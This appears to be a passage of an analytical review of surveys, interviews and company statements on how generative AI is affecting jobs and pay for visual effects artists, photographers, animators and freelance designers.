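Clients could answer the question better than photographers can. DJS Research (2026) asked customers of stock-image sites about their use of AI in a survey for the British competition authority's inquiry into the merger of Getty Images and Shutterstock. But those customers license existing pictures, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable survey of clients who commission shoots.

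### What entertainment executives expected

Employers know their own staffing plans but may misjudge what software will be able to do. For *Future Unscripted* (2024), the consultancy CVL Economics surveyed 300 executives and managers in American entertainment companies in November and December 2023. Nearly two thirds expected generative AI to help consolidate or replace job titles in their division within three years. CVL combined these expectations with research on which tasks AI could do, and estimated that 203,800 jobs would be "disrupted" by 2026.

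CVL counted a job as disrupted if a company merged it with another, replaced it with a new kind of job or eliminated it. A roto artist's job could therefore count as disrupted even if the artist stayed employed and now spends the day correcting automatic outlines. The estimate covers only employees on company payrolls, and CVL expected the number to be much higher with freelancers included. About 118,500 of the jobs in the estimate were in film, television and animation, or 21.4 percent of that industry, and 52,400 were in games.

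The three years covered by CVL's forecast are almost over. US film and media employers have cut roughly 190,000 to 200,000 jobs since late 2022, which is close to the forecast, but largely by coincidence. The job counts start about a year before CVL's survey, so they include losses from the 2023 strikes and the first cuts after the streaming boom. They also leave out games companies. Written publishing alone lost more than 70,000 jobs, whereas CVL's total leaves only about 31,000 for publishing, broadcasting and streaming together.

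Film and television come closest to the forecast, with more than 100,000 jobs lost where 118,500 were forecast to be disrupted. But the slump in filming could explain much of that loss without AI. The forecast's definition of disruption also includes jobs that change without disappearing, which no official statistic counts, so the decline in employment neither confirms nor refutes it.

One of CVL's results also suggests that the executives answered loosely. Three quarters said that generative AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division. Yet only 25 percent of the companies had a generative AI program in place, and another 47 percent were planning one or at an early stage. Some staff may have been using the tools without a formal program. But a year after ChatGPT's release, so many companies are unlikely to have already cut or consolidated jobs using software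 they had barely begun to introduce.

The executives' predictions for particular jobs are more useful. In film, television and animation, about a third expected losses among 3D modellers, a quarter among compositors, and 15 percent among illustrators and animators. In the early freelance records, by contrast, the fall in postings was clearer for graphic design than for 3D modelling. CVL also expected the worst effects on entry-level jobs, which would leave studios with fewer people to promote ten or twenty years later. Automatic rotoscoping could have the same effect, but CVL's figures are not enough to tell.

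### Adobe's more optimistic figures

Adobe's researchers reached a different conclusion in *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (June 2026). They describe "redistribution rather than replacement" and report that American job advertisements for creative professionals rose 8 percent in about six months. Adobe sells generative AI tools, so it benefits if artists believe AI will help them.

The 8 percent rise in advertisements, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026, is weak evidence because Adobe's two counts come from different sources. The first used the job site Indeed and the portfolio sites Behance and Dribbble. After Indeed changed its policy, Adobe took the second from the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs. The difference could easily come from the switch, or from the time of year. The same problem affects the finding that the share of advertisements asking for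 AI skills rose from 10 to 15 percent.

The survey in the report is stronger, partly because respondents didn't know Adobe was conducting it. In April 2026 the company questioned 1,433 people in the United States and Britain, of whom 606 were creative professionals and the rest hobbyists and other creators. Among the American professionals, 84.8 percent were positive about AI's effect on brainstorming, and 46.2 percent were likely to call AI a threat to their profession, compared with 51.2 percent of the British professionals.

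Adobe's respondents were far more willing to use AI than those in the survey by Jiang and colleagues. Among American photo professionals, 57.6 percent made substantial use of generative AI to remove distracting background elements, and 45.1 percent used it to retouch colour and tone. Only 8.1 percent used it to set up cameras and lights. Some photographers clearly refuse to use generative AI and others use it every day, but the two surveys' results differ too much to show how many there are of each.

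The retouching figures fit the idea that software saves photographers time without replacing them. The Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative work in the age of generative AI* draws a similar conclusion from worker surveys, in which artists report using AI mostly for early steps such as ideas and drafts. But these surveys don't show how often clients use AI instead of hiring artists, because they ask artists who still have work.

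Several of Adobe's respondents said they were making fewer pictures for social media because clients now generated them, and others described clients who accepted AI work that was merely good enough. Respondents said demand for advertisements and other important work had held up, and some clients banned generated people from finished advertisements. Social media pictures are small, frequent jobs that can keep a freelancer going between larger ones.

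Adobe also estimates that about 12 million American adults are training for creative work, roughly three times the number of current creative professionals and students combined. More than half have no formal creative education, and 77 percent consider generative AI very or extremely important to their future careers. Many will never sell a picture, but if one in twenty did, 600,000 newcomers would join the market. Working artists would then face the extra competition that Ruta and colleagues predicted, even if clients ordered as much as before.

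## Reports from studios and photo shoots

Interviews, company announcements and photographers' own accounts show how clients and studios use image software, and who loses or keeps a job as a result. They can't show how often this happens, because researchers interview people who agree to talk, companies announce what suits them, and journalists look for striking cases. Even a random sample would have to be large to measure it. If 14 percent of all artists had lost a job to AI, a random sample of 20 artists would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

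### Why few generated pictures reach the finished film

For *The Limits of Disruption* (2026), Narayan, Nairn and colleagues interviewed 12 effects artists with Hollywood credits and analysed 26 news articles from January to June 2025. They found that artists valued generative AI mainly for early ideas and quick mock-ups, and seldom used it for the images audiences see. Many artists declined to take part because they were frustrated with their industry, where the effects group Technicolor had collapsed early in 2025. The 12 who agreed may therefore have been doing better than most.

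One studio owner used AI to check early whether to build a shot in full 3D or assemble it from flatter layers. This kept artists from spending days on the wrong approach. In another case, AI-generated work helped win approval for a concept, but artists then had to rebuild everything in their usual modelling and texturing programs.

One of the artists' technical reasons for rebuilding was low resolution. An artist who works with image generators told Narayan and colleagues that the tools run best at low resolutions such as 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels). A frame of 3,840 by 2,160, a common size for streaming, has nine times as many pixels, so software has to estimate most of the detail.

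File formats cause more trouble. Generators often need pictures with 8 bits per colour, which allows 256 levels of brightness. Studios use OpenEXR files, which also record light far brighter than a screen can show. If a director wants a bright window darkened, an OpenEXR file still contains the clouds outside, but an 8-bit picture may contain only white. The 256 levels also limit depth maps. Spread evenly over a scene 100 metres deep, they are about 39 centimetres apart, so a compositor couldn't use the map to place smoke between two actors standing closer together than that.

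Compositors keep the sky, the street and the actors in separate layers so that they can change one without touching the others. A generated picture is a single layer, so an artist who dislikes the street may have to generate the whole picture again and lose a good sky. If a shot has five elements and each attempt has an even chance of getting any one of them right, getting all five right in the same picture takes 32 attempts on average (2⁵). An artist who could work on one element at a time would need only ten smaller attempts on average. Editing programs that change only a marked area reduce the problem.

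Scenes with many shots are even harder. One artist tried to replace a face with a generator, but it produced a different version in each shot. Generators also start from random noise, while studios want a process that gives the same result every time, because many people revise a shot over months.

Some obstacles are legal. Studios often don't know which copyrighted pictures a public generator was trained on, and they worry that a client's unreleased designs could end up in the generator's training data. The studio owner therefore bans staff from putting clients' material into public models. Some artists instead use closed systems or tools such as CopyCat, which they train on their own material.

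Restricting AI to the early stages doesn't protect everybody, because early ideas and mock-ups are paid work too. Studios hire concept artists, storyboard artists and previsualisation artists, who make rough animated versions of scenes before filming. *PrevizWhiz* (2026), by Hu, Brudy and colleagues, presents a previsualisation program developed at the software company Autodesk. The filmmaker places simple shapes and a camera in a 3D scene, chooses how closely a generator should follow it, and can add a reference video for gestures. The generator then produces a styled clip. Conventional 3D previsualisation needs detailed models and skilled animators, so a director who is happy with such clips may hire fewer animators. Like the Auckland artists, Hu and colleagues say that poor consistency over time and too little fine control are obstacles to using video generators in production.

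### Tracing outlines and checking the results

People in visual effects give different accounts of how far AI has automated rotoscoping. In the news articles that Narayan and colleagues collected, an executive at the effects studio Digital Domain said AI tools were already making progress in automating it. Two junior artists told the researchers they were still tracing by hand, though one had repeatedly heard that beginners wouldn't need to do it any more. A more experienced artist estimated that AI could do about 75 percent of the work and a talented person would do the rest. They could all be right, since studios use different tools and someone still has to do the remaining quarter.

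Otis College, which attributes California's lost creative jobs to high costs and industry restructuring in its report, also interviewed more than 20 of the state's creative workers in late 2025 and early 2026. They said AI is most reliable at rotoscoping, removing wires, enlarging pictures, logging footage and adjusting the length of music. The results of these tasks are easy to check. For example, an editor can see whether a wire is gone. AI did worse at tasks that depend on taste, such as matching a shot to a director's idea.

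None of the interviewees described AI taking over a whole role. This is only weak evidence that it never does, because the researchers interviewed creative professionals about their current work and would probably have missed anyone who had lost a role and left the trade. Some interviewees were also software developers.

Artists spend some of the time that software saves on checking its output, which Otis College calls an automation tax. In a hypothetical five-second shot with 120 outlines, tracing each one by hand takes ten minutes, or 20 hours in total. If software gets 90 right and the artist needs a minute to check each outline, checking all 120 and redoing the other 30 takes seven hours. If it gets only 30 right and each check takes three minutes, the total is 21 hours, an hour more than by hand. The same tool can therefore save most of the work in one studio and none in another.

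One effects company owner described such a failure on a high-profile television production. Fifteen artists had to fix the AI's output, and the owner said their pay cancelled out any savings. Otis College says the production spent more on supervision than the traditional method would have cost, but the owner's words don't quite support that, and neither gives a budget. Still, the case shows that a studio can adopt AI without needing fewer artists, at least for a while.

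When AI does save time, artists may not benefit. Interviewees said that managers responded with tighter deadlines and more work, and that some accepted lower quality. A 3D animator compared the rising demands to an arms race. A video editor kept quiet about using AI for fear of looking expendable. If many people do the same, employers and researchers will underestimate how much time the software saves.

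Customers can also keep AI out. An art director at a video game studio said the studio bans it, partly because fans object and partly because it isn't good enough at two-dimensional art.

### Netflix and the effects studios in 2026

Company statements from 2026 describe much wider use. In January, Hogg (2026) wrote in *The Evolving Coexistence of Man, Machine and the Art of VFX* that AI had not yet affected work beyond the concept stage. Otis College noted that Netflix's first letter to shareholders that year mentioned AI mostly in connection with advertising and merchandising. By July, Netflix had reported using generative AI on roughly 300 titles in six months, mostly in post-production, according to *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (Lang, 2026). Productions used it to enlarge crowds, create historical battles and make establishing shots, which show where a scene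 takes place.

Some of the increase may reflect fuller reporting, since Netflix had already talked in 2025 about an AI-assisted effects sequence in the Argentine series *The Eternaut*. The number of titles is also a poor measure of the amount of work, because a film with one altered shot counts as much as a series with hundreds.

Netflix's documentary series *The American Experiment* has 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage". Ted Sarandos, the company's co-chief executive, said the footage took half the time and cost half as much as it would have with other methods. He added that productions would often have dropped such shots because they couldn't afford them.

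If Sarandos is right, much of this footage would not otherwise have been made. At half the price, the 17 minutes cost Netflix as much as 8.5 minutes made another way. Spending on such footage therefore rose if the series would otherwise have contained less than 8.5 minutes of it, and fell if it would have contained more. The break-even point for artists' pay would be lower, because some of the new spending goes on software and computing. Only the production's earlier plans could show which case applies, and Sarandos was speaking to investors, who like to hear about both savings and better programmes.

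Netflix also paid $587 million for InterPositive, an AI company founded by the actor and director Ben Affleck, according to Grumiaux (2026), in *Netflix utilise déjà l'IA générative sur près de 300 séries et films*. Job advertisements for a new Netflix animation unit described it as built around generative AI. After Cartoon Brew reported on the advertisements, Netflix called the unit "artist-led" and said its main animation studio would keep using traditional techniques.

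Effects studios talk about AI more cautiously. Mohsen Mousavi, a vice-president at the Netflix-owned studio Eyeline, explained its approach at the View Conference, an animation and effects event in Turin. According to Фильм Про's *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*, a Russian summary of a report in *Variety*, Eyeline films the actors and then uses AI to change the location, crowd, lighting or even camera position, rather than generating shots from a written request. Mousavi said that generative models can do 60 to 70 percent of the work and that the last 30 percent is what matters in film.

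This method keeps the performance but could reduce the work available to other people. A production that can change the location afterwards may not need to travel, and one that can add a crowd needs fewer extras. The method also gives effects artists new work, because they have to finish the last 30 percent.

Seven studio heads, from companies including Sony Pictures Imageworks, Industrial Light & Magic and Skydance Animation, discussed jobs at the View Conference in October (Lang, 2026, *Animation And VFX Leaders Discuss AI And Jobs At View Conference*). They generally presented AI as part of a broader change in technology. Shawn Walsh of the Cinesite group argued against replacing a whole process with one whose outcome nobody knows. He expected studios to need effects artists "for the foreseeable future to manage this transition". Laurens Ehrmann, founder of the French studio The Yard,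 stressed training artists' judgement as the tools get faster.

Walsh's statement doesn't rule out job losses. Studios may need artists to manage a transition but need fewer of them, or need them only until it is over. Studio heads also have reason to reassure artists who fear for their jobs, because they have to keep their goodwill. Companies selling the technology have reason to overstate how widely it is used. *View Conference’s AI Sales Pitches Were Exhausting* (Lang, 2026) describes promoters at the event, one with the job title of AI evangelist, insisting that everyone already uses it.

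### Layoffs and the reasons companies give

In July 2026 Disney began cutting hundreds of jobs, and Pixar was among the divisions hit hardest. Lang (2026) reports in *Pixar Hit By Disney Layoffs Amid ‘Long And Lean’ Production Shift* that Pixar had earned more than $1.2 billion at the box office that year, most of it from *Toy Story 5*. A shortage of hits therefore can't explain the cuts.

A longtime employee said that Pixar would limit each future film to 16,500 person-weeks of labour (a person-week is one person working for a week), down from between 18,500 and more than 20,000. The new limit is about 11 percent below the lower figure and at least 17 percent below the higher one. To keep the same number of people busy, Pixar would have to make roughly one extra film for every five to eight it made before.

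Neither Disney nor the employees whom Lang quotes named AI as the cause. A source at the studio said the company had announced a "long and lean" production schedule, which suggests smaller crews working for longer. Pixar may expect software to do the missing work, and it develops its own, but its most relevant tool here, the render denoiser, mostly saves computing time. A studio can also save person-weeks by choosing simpler designs, revising scenes less often or sending work elsewhere, and the figures don't show which of these methods Pixar plans to use.

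The closest Disney has come to naming technology as a reason for layoffs was in April, when it cut about 1,000 jobs across the company. Its chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, then said he wanted "a more agile and technologically-enabled workforce". He didn't mention AI in that phrase, and he was talking about the whole company, including its television channels and theme parks. An earlier round in January came after Disney merged its marketing departments. Paramount's 2025 layoffs likewise followed a takeover.

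Companies may hide AI's role in job cuts, since blaming a reorganisation is less likely to anger artists and audiences. But blaming AI may please investors who want returns from the technology. The reason a company gives is therefore weak evidence for or against AI having caused the cuts.

### Photographers whose clients use AI

Photographers usually learn that a client is using AI before or after a shoot, because the client's requests change. The photographer Jack Davison asked his 366,000 Instagram followers about this after seeing it more often in commercial work. PetaPixel's *Photographers Raise Concerns as AI Use Surges Among Clients* describes the replies and a *Vogue* article about them. Clients had asked Davison to replace backgrounds with AI, animate still pictures and copy AI mock-ups. He refuses such work, and admits that he can afford to. Another photographer reported losing two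 good clients by refusing.

Mock-ups, which the trade calls scamps, used to be rough sketches that left the details open. An AI-generated one looks like a finished photograph, so the client arrives with a fixed idea and may not understand why the photographer can't reproduce it within the budget. The photographer still has the job, but spends more time explaining and has less influence over the picture. The agency Webber has changed its contracts so that it must approve any mock-up or briefing made with AI. The people who used to draw the sketches may have lost work, though the photographers wouldn't necessarily know.

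In another case, a photographer sold a client unrestricted use of a set of pictures for a single fee, known as a full buyout. The client then said there would be no more work because it would use AI to make new versions of those pictures. The client stated this reason directly, although the story comes from someone who told Davison about it.

A buyout used to let a client print the same pictures as often as it liked. Now the client can also use them with an image generator to make next season's pictures, so photographers who still ask the old fee are charging too little for the future work they give up. They could charge more or prohibit AI use in the contract. The people in the pictures are affected too, since they may have agreed to appear in one campaign but not in every later variation.

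Charlotte Long delivered fashion photographs to a client and later saw that the client had turned them into an AI video for social media. She was alarmed at first and then impressed, but said she might have changed details such as the lighting if she had known. It is unclear whether the client would otherwise have paid a film crew or gone without a video.

PetaPixel doesn't report fees or the number of cancelled shoots in these cases, so they can't show how much money photographers have lost. They do help explain what the surveys measure. The 58 percent of British respondents who said they had lost work to AI could include photographers who refused to use it, lost a repeat booking, or had a client buy a smaller job.

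### Freelancers who use the tool they fear

Freelancers in Bangladesh sell logos and other designs to foreign clients through websites such as Upwork and Fiverr. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), Hasan interviewed 30 freelancers there between May and August 2025. Eleven worked in design and media, and most of the others in software, marketing or writing. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups.

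Eleven of the 16 people who saw AI replacing work thought it would replace beginners, basic tasks such as simple logos, or other trades rather than their own work. A web developer, for example, said AI had hurt graphic design and writing but that demand for web work was still high. These workers thought they could stay safe by using AI and learning new skills.

Hasan calls their situation an adoption bind. Each freelancer gains by working faster, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so prices fall for everyone. One man who had moved from graphic design to academic writing recalled an unwritten rule among freelancers against designing a logo for less than five dollars. Designers now charge one to three dollars. At two dollars, a designer needs two and a half times as many orders to earn the same as at five.

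The same man blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template websites such as Canva. His account supports Ruta and colleagues' warning about more competition from novices, but only some of those novices would have needed AI to enter the trade. Hasan notes that no participant said their own use of AI had lowered their prices, and that the interviews don't prove AI caused the fall.

AI can also lower what clients offer even when they don't use it. A woman who does search and social media marketing said that when she asks why a client is offering less, the client answers that AI could do the job too. Tests of what AI can do would not measure this effect, because it depends on what clients believe AI can do.

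Clients also use AI for part of a job. One designer said many now generate an idea and send it to her as the brief, much as photographers' clients do with mock-ups, and she then redoes it. A web developer said clients often build 60 to 70 percent of a software project with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior person for a smaller job than they would once have ordered.

Only three of the 30 participants directly described pressure on prices, and four described changed expectations. Hasan recruited through personal contacts and Facebook groups, 25 participants were students, and nobody else checked how Hasan classified the answers. The interviews therefore illustrate one way prices can fall, but the figures don't apply to Bangladeshi freelancers in general.

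### How beginners learn the trade

Many people in these accounts worry most about beginners. They argue that beginners learn by doing simple paid jobs, that software is taking those jobs first, and that the trade will later run short of experienced people. No single studio or client has much reason to prevent this. If a studio pays to train a beginner, a competitor can hire the trained artist a few years later.

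The shortage would also take years to appear. Suppose a studio loses four senior artists a year and replaces them by promoting juniors. If it halves its intake of juniors, and each takes five years to become senior, it will have enough senior artists for five years and then fall short by two more each year. Counts of experienced artists therefore can't yet confirm or refute the argument.

Evidence that simple jobs are disappearing comes from several trades. An anonymous photographer told *Vogue* that losing dull, functional photography would hurt the whole industry. Davison learned on such jobs. A Bangladeshi web developer at a software company said that all the junior positions were gone and that one senior graphic designer could now do the work of four. A video editor told Otis College that employers no longer had a budget for an assistant editor and pointed to AI tools instead.

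The editor's case is weaker evidence for the argument than it seems. A production short of money may have cut the assistant first and then offered the software to make up for it, in which case the budget caused the loss and AI made it easier to accept. Otis College itself writes that the loss of entry-level roles is "not yet happening at scale". The Auckland interviews also suggest this, since the junior artists were still tracing outlines. But they didn't know whether learning the new tools was worth their time when people kept telling them that their work was about to disappear.

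It is harder to tell whether beginners need these particular jobs. Tracing the same figure for weeks probably teaches an artist less than building a whole shot, and software that does the tracing could let beginners start on more interesting work. They can also practise at home with tools that used to be too expensive. But Otis College stresses what juniors learn by working beside experienced people, and practice at home doesn't replace that. If that is what matters, studios could keep training beginners without giving them outlines to trace, but they would have to pay people whose work they no longer need as much.

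Photographers have less support, because many work for themselves and have no employer to plan their training. Beginners learn to handle nervous clients and badly lit rooms on small paid jobs, which a shop doesn't offer if it generates its catalogue images with AI. They can also start by assisting an established photographer, but there is less of that work when clients cancel larger shoots.

Hasan suggests testing the argument on freelance platforms by tracking the share of jobs won by new accounts and the price offered for the same type of task. If newcomers win a shrinking share of logo jobs but not of jobs that AI does badly, that would be evidence that AI is shutting out newcomers. Effects studios could make a similar comparison from their payrolls by counting how many juniors they hire for each finished shot and how many are still there, in better jobs, five years later.
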